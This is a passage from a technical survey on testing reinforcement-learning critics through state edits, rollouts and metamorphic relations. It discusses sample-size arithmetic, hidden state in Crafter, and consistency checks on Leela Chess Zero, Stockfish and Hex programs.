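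Let σ be the standard deviation of the returns from one state. If it is the same for both states and the rollouts are independent, the estimated true shift has a standard error of

σ × √(2/n)

where n is the number of rollouts per state. For results of −1, 0 and +1, with 36% draws and equal numbers of wins and losses, σ is √0.64 = 0.8. A shift of size d equals two standard errors when d = 2σ√(2/n), which gives

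n = 8σ² / d²

For σ = 0.8 and d = 0.1, n is 8 × 0.64 / 0.01 = 512 rollouts per state, or 1,024 in total. But even if the true shift is 0.1, the estimate will fall below two standard errors about half the time. The last column gives the number of rollouts needed for an 80% chance that the estimate exceeds two standard errors.

| True shift | Rollouts per state for two standard errors | Rollouts per state for an 80% chance |
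|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.20 | 128 | 259 |
| 0.10 | 512 | 1,034 |
| 0.05 | 2,048 | 4,135 |

The critic returns the same number every time, so the difference between its value shift and the rollout estimate has the same standard error as the rollout estimate alone. With 512 rollouts per state, that standard error is 0.05. If the critic's value shift is −0.60 and the rollouts give −0.48, the difference of 0.12 is 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the critic overstates the effect.

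Very small samples can hide real differences. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) studied agents that repair computer networks and resumed each recorded state four times. Of the 102 states that came just before an action, 85 gave a success rate of 0 and 16 gave a rate of 1, so the estimated change in value was zero for most actions. An agent with a 5% chance of success will fail four times in a row 81% of the time, so finding no change with four rollouts per state is poor evidence that an edit does nothing.

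Estimating only the average shift over many states takes far fewer rollouts per state. With 3,483 edited pairs, one rollout from each state and σ = 0.8, the average has a standard error of about 0.02, although those rollouts would provide almost no information about any single pair.

The compute needed varies greatly between games. If AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move and a game lasts 100 plies, checking one edit with 1,024 games takes about 82 million simulations. Crafter needs much less. A hundred edited pairs with 1,024 rollouts each, at 500 steps per rollout, take 51 million steps, about half a percent of the 10 billion on which Naderi and colleagues trained the agent they tested. Stopping at 500 steps loses little, because with their discount a reward of 1 that arrives later adds less than 0.01 to the return.

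### Using the same random numbers for both states

Part of the noise comes from luck that has nothing to do with the edit. In one rollout a zombie may wander towards the player, and in another it may wander away. If both states get the same luck, much of it cancels in the subtraction. The researcher gives the first rollout from each state one random seed, the second rollout from each state another, and so on. With a correlation of ρ between the paired returns, the standard error becomes

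σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.75, 128 paired rollouts per state are as precise as 512 independent ones. To estimate the standard error, the researcher can take the difference within each pair and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √n. The formula for independent rollouts would overstate the standard error because it ignores the correlation within pairs.

A shared seed keeps the luck the same only while both rollouts use their random numbers for the same purposes. If the simulator draws one number for each zombie's move and the edit removes a zombie, every later draw goes to a different purpose, and the luck in the two games soon becomes unrelated. Separate random streams for the creatures, the world and the agent's actions help to prevent this. In chess, the only randomness is usually in the players' choices, so the correlation tends to fade once the two games reach different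 positions. Shared seeds are still worth trying because they require no extra computation and leave the average unbiased.

### Critics compared with actual returns

The best-known early comparison, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), examined critics in simulated robot tasks such as walking and hopping. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains a policy and a critic together, or with a related method called TRPO. On states kept out of training, the critics' estimates closely matched the targets that training would have used, but they differed from the actual returns by about 50%.

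Both results can hold because each target combined the previous critic's estimate with a correction from observed rewards, and wasn't simply a return. A critic could therefore fit its targets well while both the critic and the targets stayed wrong. On the training states, the error against returns was also small. The held-out states came from the agent's normal play, so they weren't unusual.

Ilyas and colleagues approximated the true value function with another network, fitted to returns from 5 million state-action pairs, rather than repeating rollouts from each state. Some of the 50% may therefore reflect luck in individual episodes. Their critics still helped training, since agents trained without one earned little more than a tenth of the reward. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, still found that critics fit actual returns poorly,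 and proposed searching among slightly altered copies of the network for a better fit.

More recent work measures changes in value with repeated rollouts. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of critics for language models that solve mathematics problems. Each state is the text written so far, and the return is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers took 64 solutions, stopped each at 19 intermediate points and let the model finish from every point 128 times. They then added batches of 64 completions, up to 256, until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 either side of the estimate.

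In these unedited states, the success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimate hardly moved and sometimes went the wrong way. Some of the measured changes are noise. Even 256 rollouts meet the 0.04 limit only when the success rate is below about 12% or above 88%, and near 50% a difference of up to 0.09 between two points could easily be chance. The sharpest changes are probably too large to be chance.

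Li and colleagues trace part of the flatness to the loss. Every state in an episode has the same target, the final result R. If v̄ is the average of the critic's estimates v₁ to v_T in that episode, then

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the episode. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the correct values would still give the lowest loss, because different episodes pass through different states. With limited data, the penalty can shrink real differences in value. AlphaZero also gives every position in a game the same result as its target, so the same algebra applies whenever the training data include many positions from one game.

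The same flattening appeared in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid without falling into holes. As the researchers enlarged the grid and kept the training settings the same, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. In the language-model experiments, applying the loss to only a few widely spaced states per solution reduced the error in the estimates. Measured relative to each solution's average, the error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the solution.

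Using too few rollouts to estimate success rates can also make a critic look worse than it is. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared a critic's ranking of possible next states with success rates from three rollouts per state. The critic ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly, and 71% of the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between its estimates. But if two states had true success rates of 60% and 50%, even a perfect critic would match the order observed in three rollouts per state only 63% of the time, excluding ties. The 57% is therefore weaker evidence against the critic than it seems. Choosing actions by the critic's estimates did raise the agent's success rate from 56.9% to 70.4%.

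### The Crafter edits and their expected order

Naderi and colleagues (October 2026) carried out the most extensive set of edits to a critic's input in Crafter, but they checked the results against an order they set themselves. Their PPO agent trained on Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the game, and received the state as symbols instead of pixels. They froze the network after 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes, with a median length of 632 steps. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of these episodes.

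For each test, they selected suitable states from these episodes, made several edited versions of each and used the rules of Crafter to decide which version should be worth most. A state counted as a success only if the critic's estimates met every inequality in the expected order. The last column below gives the success rate for a critic whose estimates were in random order, which is calculated from those inequalities and not reported in the study.

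| Edit | Expected order | Cases | Success rate (95% interval) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap early and late inventories | The late inventory has the lower value in both states | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% (88.45–89.67) | 25% |
| Remove diamond, iron pickaxe or both | Diamond with pickaxe is highest | 3,483 | 95.61% (94.92–96.27) | 25% |
| Remove iron, stone pickaxe or both | Iron with pickaxe is highest | 6,567 | 87.67% (86.87–88.46) | 25% |
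| Make a ripe plant unripe | The ripe plant is higher | 1,883 | 99.31% (98.94–99.63) | 50% |
| Vary visible water, thirst and health | Water adds most when health is low and thirst is greatest | 9,473 | 82.25% (81.48–83.01) | 23% |
| Vary visible cows, hunger and health | Cows add most when health is low and hunger is greatest | 9,692 | 83.24% (82.51–83.98) | 23% |

All the rates are far above chance. The intervals are narrow because there were many episodes, but all the episodes came from one training run, so another agent trained the same way might give different rates.

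For the inventory swap, Naderi and colleagues took two states from each episode, one fifth and four fifths of the way through, and exchanged only the 12 inventory entries. For the diamond test, they used the moment just before the agent first mined a diamond, when it was facing the diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. The critic therefore only had to recognise a reward one action away. They acknowledge that the test gives little evidence of whether the critic can value a diamond on the far side of the map. They also replaced each removed diamond with stone, which the agent can mine, so the replacement wasn't neutral.

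The water test compares one value shift with another. At health h and water level r, the researchers calculated

Δ(h, r) = v(h, r, water in view) − v(h, r, no water in view)

They expected Δ(2, 0) to be positive and larger than Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0) and Δ(9, 9). At low health, the critic valued water more for a thirsty agent than for one with a full water level in 98.47% of states. It was less reliable about health. With the water level at zero, water added more value at low health than at full health in 85.63% of states. The food results followed the same pattern.

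Naderi and colleagues report no rollouts from the edited states, so the size of these effects is unchecked. Checking it would take more rollouts than checking a single shift, because comparing two shifts involves four averages. If all four are independent and each uses n rollouts, the standard error is 2σ/√n. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with σ = 0.8 then takes 1,024 rollouts from each of the four states.

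One of the limitations Naderi and colleagues report also shows how hard it is to set an order in advance. The critic typically rated visible stone higher without a wood pickaxe than with one, even though mining stone requires the pickaxe. They attribute this to the critic using inventory to judge how many rewards remain. Stone is common, so the critic's order may well be correct for normal play.

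### A record that the observation leaves out

Crafter gives each reward only once per episode, so it keeps a record of the achievements completed. The agent's observation doesn't include this record, so the agent has only indirect evidence, such as its inventory, of what it has already done. Naderi and colleagues don't analyse what this means for the inventory swap, but their description of the rewards implies that one edited observation can have more than one true value, depending on which achievements the agent has already completed.

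Write o for the observation and h for the hidden record. The policy value is V(o, h), but the critic receives only o. The estimate that best fits its training is an average over the records that accompanied that observation:

v(o) = Σ P(h | o) × V(o, h)

Here P(h | o) is how often record h occurred with observation o in training. The critic's lower estimate when a pickaxe appears can therefore be correct if the hidden record also changes, as it does in normal play.

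Suppose an agent without a stone pickaxe would make one after 50 steps and mine its first iron after 100. With a discount of 0.99 and no other rewards, the state is worth 0.605 + 0.366 = 0.971. If a researcher adds a stone pickaxe to the inventory, the agent can mine the iron after 50 steps. The true shift in value depends on the record and on what the agent does next.

| Hidden record | What the agent does | Value after the edit | True shift |
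|---|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe already made | Mines the iron at step 50 | 0.605 | −0.37 |
| Pickaxe not yet made | Mines the iron at step 50, makes no second pickaxe | 0.605 | −0.37 |
| Pickaxe not yet made | Mines the iron at step 50, makes a second pickaxe at step 60 | 1.152 | +0.18 |

If "everything else held fixed" includes the record, the first row is ruled out. For a perfect player who also knows the record, a fuller inventory can then only raise the value, so both inequalities in the inventory test are backwards. The expected order makes sense if the record changes with the inventory, or if the agent fails to make the tools again. The 89.1% may show something about how the critic uses inventory, but it doesn't establish that the value shifts are correct.

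The pickaxe tests have the same ambiguity. Naderi and colleagues excluded states in which the agent carried enough material to replace the missing pickaxe, since it might collect a reward for the new pickaxe and another for the diamond or iron. This removed 21 states from the diamond test but 3,281 from the iron test, a third of the total. An agent without the materials might still find them nearby. If it earned both rewards k steps later, they would be worth 2 × 0.99ᵏ, more than an immediate reward of 1 if k is at most 68. But if the record already includes the pickaxe, making another earns nothing. A stone pickaxe needs only wood, stone and a nearby table, so some of the critic's "failures" in the iron test might be reasonable guesses about the record.

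Rollouts can resolve this without much extra work. As long as the record affects only the rewards, the memoryless agent behaves the same way whatever the record contains. The researcher can play each episode once, save the list of completed achievements, and add up the rewards under each possible record. A fuller record never gives a higher return from the same episode. If the edited state is worth less than the original even with an empty record, it is worth less with every other record too.

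The plant test depends on another hidden quantity, the time until an unripe plant ripens. Changing the plant from ripe to unripe lowered the critic's estimate by 0.652 on average. If the edit only delayed the agent's eating the plant by k steps, the true loss would be 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which equals 0.652 when k is about 105. If the plant ripened sooner, the critic's shift would be larger than the true loss, and if it never ripened or the agent abandoned it, the shift would be too small. The researcher has to choose the plant's age to play on from the edited state, and should report that choice with the result.

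### When the policy fails on the edited state

An edit can confuse the player in the rollouts as well as the critic. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) came close to doing the full check for edited states. They built a copy of the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. Their copy let them edit the game itself and continue play from the altered states.

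One study tested a network that estimates the return from each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Before the game began, the researchers filled in up to four segments, added a segment, moved the player, removed enemies or shifted one enemy along its path. They then compared the network's estimates with the returns that followed. In normal games, the errors were small and roughly balanced around zero. After the edits, the network always overestimated the value, so its value shifts were too high.

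The low returns came largely from the agent's behaviour. After some edits it mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it crossed a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though the edit brought the level closer to completion.

To find out how playable the edited games were, Witty and colleagues trained other agents on them. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward in games with filled segments and 90% with random starting positions. A critic that lowered its estimate slightly would therefore be about right for an agent trained on such games but badly wrong for the agent under test. This comparison doesn't help with removed enemies, since the agent trained without them earned only 14% of the normal reward. An agent that explored more in training, by starting each episode with 50 random actions, earned almost twice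 as much as the original agent on the edited games.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used edits to test claims based on saliency maps. These maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and are often made by blurring each part and measuring the change. When the output is a critic's estimate, the map shows many small value shifts. Atrey et al. also surveyed 11 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence.

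Atrey and colleagues edited the game state instead of the pixels, so that the simulator drew a consistent image. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, they tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but the highlighting changed when they moved the bricks sideways, which it shouldn't have if the agent had learned about tunnels in general. They also warn against "fat-hand" edits, which change more than the researcher intends. For example, moving the player to test one feature can also change its distance from every enemy.

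In their experiment with Amidar's displayed score, they reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant or made it count down. A sensible player would ignore these changes, but each one altered the reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, typically because the agent died early. The saliency maps stayed much the same. If a critic had lowered its value estimate when the score changed, someone reasoning from the game's rules would have called the shift false, but rollouts with that agent could have supported it.

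Naderi and colleagues found another way a policy can shape the reference. In 69.0% of their episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, while each point of lost health carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent about to do this gains nothing from a nearby lake, even if it is thirsty. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often. Rollouts with the two agents could therefore give different true shifts for the same added water.

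It is best to run the rollouts with the agent the critic was trained to predict, then repeat them with a player that can play well from the edited state. If the value shift matches only the first result, the critic is accurately predicting an agent that plays badly because of the edit. If it matches only the second, the critic has failed to predict that the agent would play badly. Watching some of the episodes also helps, because it is hard to tell from an average that an agent stood still for 500 steps.

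### Stronger and weaker players

One large test of how results depend on the players used chess openings. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish play 17,400 games against itself across three strength settings. Each game began with one of ten first moves for White, or with 1. e4 and one of ten replies for Black. They played 290 games for each opening at each setting. Each opening was in effect a starting state, and each game was a rollout.

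White's share of wins fell from 51.0% at the lowest setting to 42.4% at the highest, while draws rose from 1.1% to 16.2%. The opening with the most wins for White also changed, from 1. e4 to 1. d4 to 1. Nf3. However, statistical tests gave no reliable evidence that the differences between openings had changed, so these results don't show that the best opening depends on strength.

For value shifts, the differences between openings matter more than the overall results, because a change of players that moves two states' values by the same amount doesn't change the shift between them. Flick and colleagues caution that their design could have missed real effects. In simulations where one opening's advantage changed by 12 percentage points between settings, their overall test detected the change only 39% of the time. Openings are also fairly balanced, and differences in skill can matter much more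 when an edit leaves one side with a difficult defence, as in rook and bishop against rook.

A mismatch between the players had a larger effect on the values themselves. In a later experiment, Black played at a setting of 2000 in 18 longer opening lines. Black's average score was 64.55% when White played at 1800 and 46.97% when White also played at 2000. These scores correspond to average values of +0.29 and −0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. A researcher who used one opponent for the original state and another for the edited one could mistake that change for the effect of the edit.

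Even the same nominal player can play differently on a different setup. Flick and colleagues repeated the first experiment on another computer with a newly written program to run the games, keeping the limit of 10 milliseconds per move. At the lowest setting, draws rose from 1.1% to 18.8%. They can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the program, but a faster computer can search more positions in the same time. In their later experiments they limited the engine to 3,000 nodes per move instead, which is the safer choice for rollouts.

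Their sample sizes are consistent with the arithmetic for value shifts. At a win rate of about 45%, the difference between two openings with 290 games each has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. In simulations where the true win rates of ten openings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the opening with the highest observed win rate was the true best only 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening.

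Picking out an extreme result added to the uncertainty. The move 1. d3 looked weak in the first experiment, winning 40.0% of its games against 46.9% for the other first moves. In new games it won 37.4% against 40.0% for the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who uses one set of rollouts to find the most striking edit should play a new set to measure its shift.

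## Edits whose correct effect follows from the rules

Solvers, searches and rollouts all supply a reference value for each state. Some edits can be checked without one, because the rules determine how the edit affects the correct value even when nobody knows that value. For example, if a researcher takes a complicated middlegame, swaps the colours of all the pieces and gives the move to the other side, the player to move has the same prospects as before. If the critic's estimate for that player falls from 0.40 to 0.10, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

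Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. They use such relations on programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, the method is now one of the mainstream answers to it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form

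P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

where the x are inputs and the y are their true values. If the inputs satisfy P, the true values must satisfy Q. The tester finds inputs that satisfy P and checks whether the program's outputs satisfy Q.

The simplest case is an edit whose true value shift is zero, because the critic's shift is then all error. In the colour-swap example the shift is −0.30, so at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.15 or more. The relation doesn't show which one. If the true value is 0.40, only the second estimate is wrong, and if it is −0.60, both are badly wrong.

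Much less follows when the two estimates agree, because the critic may be making the same error on both states. A critic that returned 0 for every position would satisfy every invariance in chess. A network that averages its output over all symmetric versions of a position would too, even if the average is inaccurate.

Symmetries can also reveal errors when nobody knows the true effect of an edit. Suppose removing a knight shifts the critic's value by −0.70, and removing the corresponding knight from a mirrored copy of the position shifts it by −0.40. If the mirroring is exact, the two true shifts are equal, so at least one of the critic's shifts is wrong by 0.15 or more.

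### Which relations can be proved

Six relations appear in the main tests on chess engines. The values below are game-theoretic.

| Edit | When it applies | How the true value responds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the colours and the turn | Any position | Same for the player to move | Provable |
| Reflect the board left to right | No castling rights | Same | Provable |
| Rotate the board, or reflect it in any direction | No pawns or castling rights | Same | Provable |
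| Play the only legal move | One legal move | Same for each side | Provable |
| Play the engine's recommended move | The move really is best | Same for each side | Depends on the engine |
| Replace a rook or bishop with a queen | See below | Should not fall for its owner | Has exceptions |

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* when the symmetries hold. Pawns move in only one direction, so rotating the board changes the moves they can make. A left-right reflection puts an uncastled king on the d-file, where the standard castling rules don't apply. The colour swap also reflects the board from top to bottom, exchanges the two sides' castling rights and moves any en passant square to match.

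The proof for the symmetries works backwards from finished games, as a solver does. Let M be the transformation. Every legal move a in position s has exactly one matching move M(a) in M(s), and the two moves lead to matching positions:

T(M(s), M(a)) = M(T(s, a))

The edit preserves checkmate and stalemate, so a finished position has the same value as its edited version. Because a position is worth as much as its best move, the same is true of every earlier position. The edit also preserves draws by repetition and the fifty-move rule if the researcher applies it to the game history and keeps the halfmove clock.

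Policy values are equal only if the players also handle matching positions equally well. A program that has nearly always encountered kings on the g-file may play worse when a reflection puts them on the b-file, so a lower estimate from its critic could then be correct. The forced-move relation avoids this problem. Because no player has a choice, the expected result is the same before and after the move for any players, as long as the move brings no reward and the critic doesn't discount.

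The better-piece relation has exceptions, even when a queen replaces a rook. The argument for it is that a queen has all of a rook's moves, so its owner can play it as a rook, and the extra squares it attacks only limit the opponent. The same argument works for replacing a bishop, but not a knight, whose moves a queen can't copy. It fails when the rook was needed for castling, and at stalemate, where having no legal moves saves a player. In the Saavedra position, promoting to a queen instead of a rook lets the opponent draw by stalemate. An owner who would have been stalemated with a blocked rook may also have to move the queen and lose.

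Even where the argument holds, it establishes only the direction of the shift, and only for perfect play. The orderings that Naderi and colleagues set for Crafter are similar unproven assumptions.

Invariances can also test how well the critic extrapolates, because they are among the few edits that can produce an off-distribution state whose correct value shift is known. For example, a reflected middlegame may look quite unlike anything in training, but its true shift is zero. If the critic is accurate on the familiar original, nearly all of the gap between its two estimates is error on the reflected copy.

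In 349 of the 500 reflected pairs that Hu and colleagues tested, the original position had castling rights that its reflection could not have. They included a pair only if Stockfish's scores for the two positions were within 80 centipawns of each other, so for those 349 pairs the expected equality is approximate and depends on an engine's evaluations.

### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with four relations: colour swaps, forced moves, recommended moves, and rotations and reflections of the board. For the first three, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Rotations and reflections require positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they randomly generated 200,000 positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. The total of eight pieces is one more than tablebases cover.

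Each evaluation came from a search of 400 nodes and lay between −1 and 1. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
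| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swaps | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare but not negligible. About 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) contain an error of at least 0.25. In the worst examples, rotating the board or swapping the colours changed the estimated winning chance of the player whose turn it was by up to 69%.

The rows aren't directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues compared each position with seven transformed versions and kept the largest difference, which raises the rate. The low rate for colour swaps may be due more to the input format than to what the network learned. AlphaZero's input represents the board from the perspective of the player to move. If Leela's does the same, the network receives nearly identical inputs for a position and its colour-swapped copy. A researcher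 should check how a critic encodes its input before counting a passed colour-swap test in its favour.

The recommended-move check compares the evaluation before and after the engine plays its preferred move. A large drop can mean the first evaluation was too high or the move was a mistake. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force mate. The forced mate proves the second evaluation right, so the first is the one to distrust. It doesn't prove that the original position was bad for Black, who may have had a better move.

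Even a good engine should show small differences in this check, because each move removes some uncertainty about the result. Fluri and colleagues estimate this effect at around 1/N, where N is the number of plies left in the game, and don't count differences of that size as failures.

They also varied the size of the search for recommended moves:

| Nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
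|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first row is closest to what a researcher gets by reading the critic directly. Differences above 0.5 were about a hundred times as common in that row as with 400 nodes. But without search the engine also recommends more bad moves, so the row includes errors in the choice of move as well as errors in the value. Testing forced moves or rotations with one node would isolate the errors in the value.

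Past the first hundred nodes or so, more search reduces failures slowly. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes, an eightfold increase, cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The logarithm of the failure count fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the node count. At that rate, halving the number of differences above 0.05 takes about 3.7 times as many nodes, and halving the number above 0.25 takes about twice as many.

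Random sampling also understates how bad the worst cases are. Fluri and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that started from 1,000 random pawnless positions and kept those whose evaluation changed most under a 180° rotation. It then swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated this for up to 20 generations. With 1,600 nodes per evaluation and 50,000 positions in total, it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The share of differences above 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5% in three runs. The share above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to about 9%, so the algorithm had concentrated on a smaller group of positions with much larger errors.

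The same relations reveal far worse failures in evaluators that never learned from play. Hu and colleagues asked six large language models to score chess positions in centipawns. No model scored more than 10.6% of the 500 rotated pairs within 300 centipawns of each other, and the models often called a legal rotated position illegal. Some models gave ordinary scores to both positions in only a few dozen pairs. An average over those pairs would hide most of the failures, so Hu and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of consistent pairs. A study of critics that drops awkward states hides failures in the same way.

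### Stockfish and the order of its moves

In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) applied similar relations to Stockfish 15: colour swaps, reflections, playing the recommended move and replacing a piece with a better one. They tested the engine at a search depth of 10 plies on more than 40,000 positions, which included randomly generated positions, endgames, mate problems and real games. They found deviations from the expected behaviour for every relation.

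Two scores rarely match to the centipawn, so they allowed some tolerance. For scores x and y that should be equal, a pair breaks the relation only if it fails both of these conditions:

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ

|x − y| ≤ ε

The first condition allows differences that are small relative to the scores. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns both indicate a won game, and they give a ratio of 0.048, which passes even when δ is 0.05. The second condition allows differences that are small in absolute terms. Scores of 0 and 5 centipawns give a ratio of 1, the highest possible, but the difference is too small to count as a fault.

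Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the study and then changed its conditions. With the same positions, engine version and depth, they got nearly the same results. For colour swaps, 30.93% of positions broke the relation at the strictest tolerance (δ = 0.05, ε = 10) and 10.48% at the loosest (δ = 0.5, ε = 100). The better-piece relation produced very few violations, which isn't surprising because a queen usually adds so much to the score that only an enormous error would reverse the order.

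They expected deeper search to remove the violations, but on the original dataset it didn't. At depths of 15 and 20, violations of the colour swap were 6.9 percentage points more common on average, while those of the left-right reflection were 1.9 points less common. The kind of position mattered more:

| Positions | Relation | Violations at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 from real games in the original dataset | Colour swap | 7.7 points fewer than at depth 10, on average |
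| 21,000 from games on Lichess | Left-right reflection | 3.4% on average, close to 0 for ε above 30 |

The averages cover all the tolerances tested. The Lichess positions came from moves 10 to 40 of games by players of every level, so they resemble what most people ask an engine to evaluate. An edited state may be more like the randomly generated positions, where the violations persisted. The violations nearly disappeared on real games, but that is only limited reassurance about Stockfish's scores for edited positions.

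Violations can also appear at one search depth and disappear at the next. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave White a lead of 0.66 pawns. In the colour-swapped position, it gave Black a lead of 2.17. The difference of 151 centipawns and the ratio of 0.53 violate the relation even at the loosest tolerance. At depths 19 and 21, the scores agreed within a medium tolerance. Martin and colleagues let the engine run for up to 15 minutes on a sample of 200 realistic positions and found that each position had a depth beyond which no violations occurred.

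They then looked for the cause in Stockfish's code. Stockfish lists legal moves in a fixed order that depends on the squares, so reflecting the board changes the order in which it searches matching moves. Plain alpha-beta search returns the same value in any order, but Stockfish uses what it has found so far to decide which moves to search less, so a different order can lead it to examine different lines.

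To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues modified the program to examine matching moves in the same order in both positions. At depth 10, this eliminated the score difference in 95.4% of the random positions that had shown one and in 64.5% of such Lichess positions. These figures are for colour swaps, and those for reflections are similar. At depth 20, only 10.0% of the differences in random positions and 4.9% of those in Lichess positions disappeared, though about half fell below 0.4 pawns. Move order is therefore the main cause at depth 10 and a partial one at depth 20. Many of the largest differences left at depth 20 came from positions where the engine found a forced mate on one board but not on the other.

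Fluri and colleagues found independent evidence that the search matters by running an older version of Stockfish's evaluation, which uses hand-written rules instead of a network, with two search budgets. Cutting the budget from 4.1 million nodes to 81,000 raised the share of rotations and reflections with a value difference above 0.5 from 0.4% to 6.9%. Both runs used the same evaluation function, so the increase came from the reduced search.

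Two searched scores can differ because of the order in which the search considers moves, even if the value network gives both states the same value. To test the critic, the researcher should therefore compare its raw values on the two states, without search. Any gap beyond rounding then comes from the network.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are a feature of the search, not a bug. That seems right for the people who maintain Stockfish, since forcing a symmetric order would slow the program down without making it stronger. But the discrepancies still matter to someone who uses the scores as reference values. In the Carlsen position, at least one of the two depth-20 scores is wrong by 75 centipawns or more, whatever the cause. Running a colour swap on the reference engine, at the depth the study will use, takes little compute and can show how much of a measured shift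 could be noise in the reference.

### Stones that provably change nothing

Lan and colleagues needed a strong program to confirm that the stones they added to Go positions were harmless. In the game of Hex, some stones can be proved harmless. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Stones never move or leave the board, and a game can't end in a draw.

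*From Images to Connections* (2023) defines an empty cell as dead if changing its colour never changes the winner, however the rest of the board is filled. The simplest example is a cell with six black neighbours. A white stone there would touch no other white stone, and a black stone would connect nothing new, because the neighbours already form a ring.

If an edit to a Hex position puts a stone of either colour on a dead cell and leaves the turn unchanged, the true shift is exactly zero. By definition, a stone on a dead cell can't affect who wins. The edit also removes a possible move, but playing there would amount to passing, and passing never helps because an extra stone never hurts its owner.

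A group of empty cells is captured by Black if Black can answer any white move in the group in a way that makes White's stone dead. The group usually has two cells, and Black answers a white stone on one by playing on the other. Filling both cells with black stones doesn't change the position's value either, but a critic that relied on counting stones would raise its estimate for Black as if Black had made two free moves.

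These proofs depend on the rules of Hex. In Reverse Hex, a player who connects the two edges loses, so players often want to avoid moving. *The combinatorial game theory of Reverse Hex* (2026) points out that a dead cell in this game works as a free pass, and that an even number of dead cells can be ignored. Filling one of two dead cells leaves a single pass, which may decide the game. The colour of a stone added to a dead cell still makes no difference, so the researcher can compare a black stone with a white one on the same cell, but not a filled cell with an empty one.

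In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested what an AlphaZero-style Hex program had learned about dead and captured cells. The program played on a 9 by 9 board, and as Black it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional Hex program. The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect patterns from the activity in each layer of the network. The probes detected dead and captured cells less well than helpful patterns, such as two stones that the opponent can't disconnect.

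They also let the program play against itself from boards that contained a dead or captured cell. At the end of training, it still played on such a cell in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues offer an explanation other than a failure to recognize these cells. The program's loss function rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a player who is certain to win loses nothing by wasting a move. In one position where Black's win was guaranteed, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games, and it correctly valued nearly all the available moves above 0.98.

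Neither test measured how the critic's estimate changes when a stone appears on a dead cell, and Lovering and colleagues say that they ran no counterfactual study. The missing test would be simple:

1. Take positions with at least two cells that a known local pattern proves dead. Deciding whether an arbitrary cell is dead is hard, so the pattern matters.
2. Put a black stone on one and a white stone on the other. This keeps the number of stones consistent with whose turn it is.
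3. Record the value shift without search, then exchange the colours of the two added stones and record it again.

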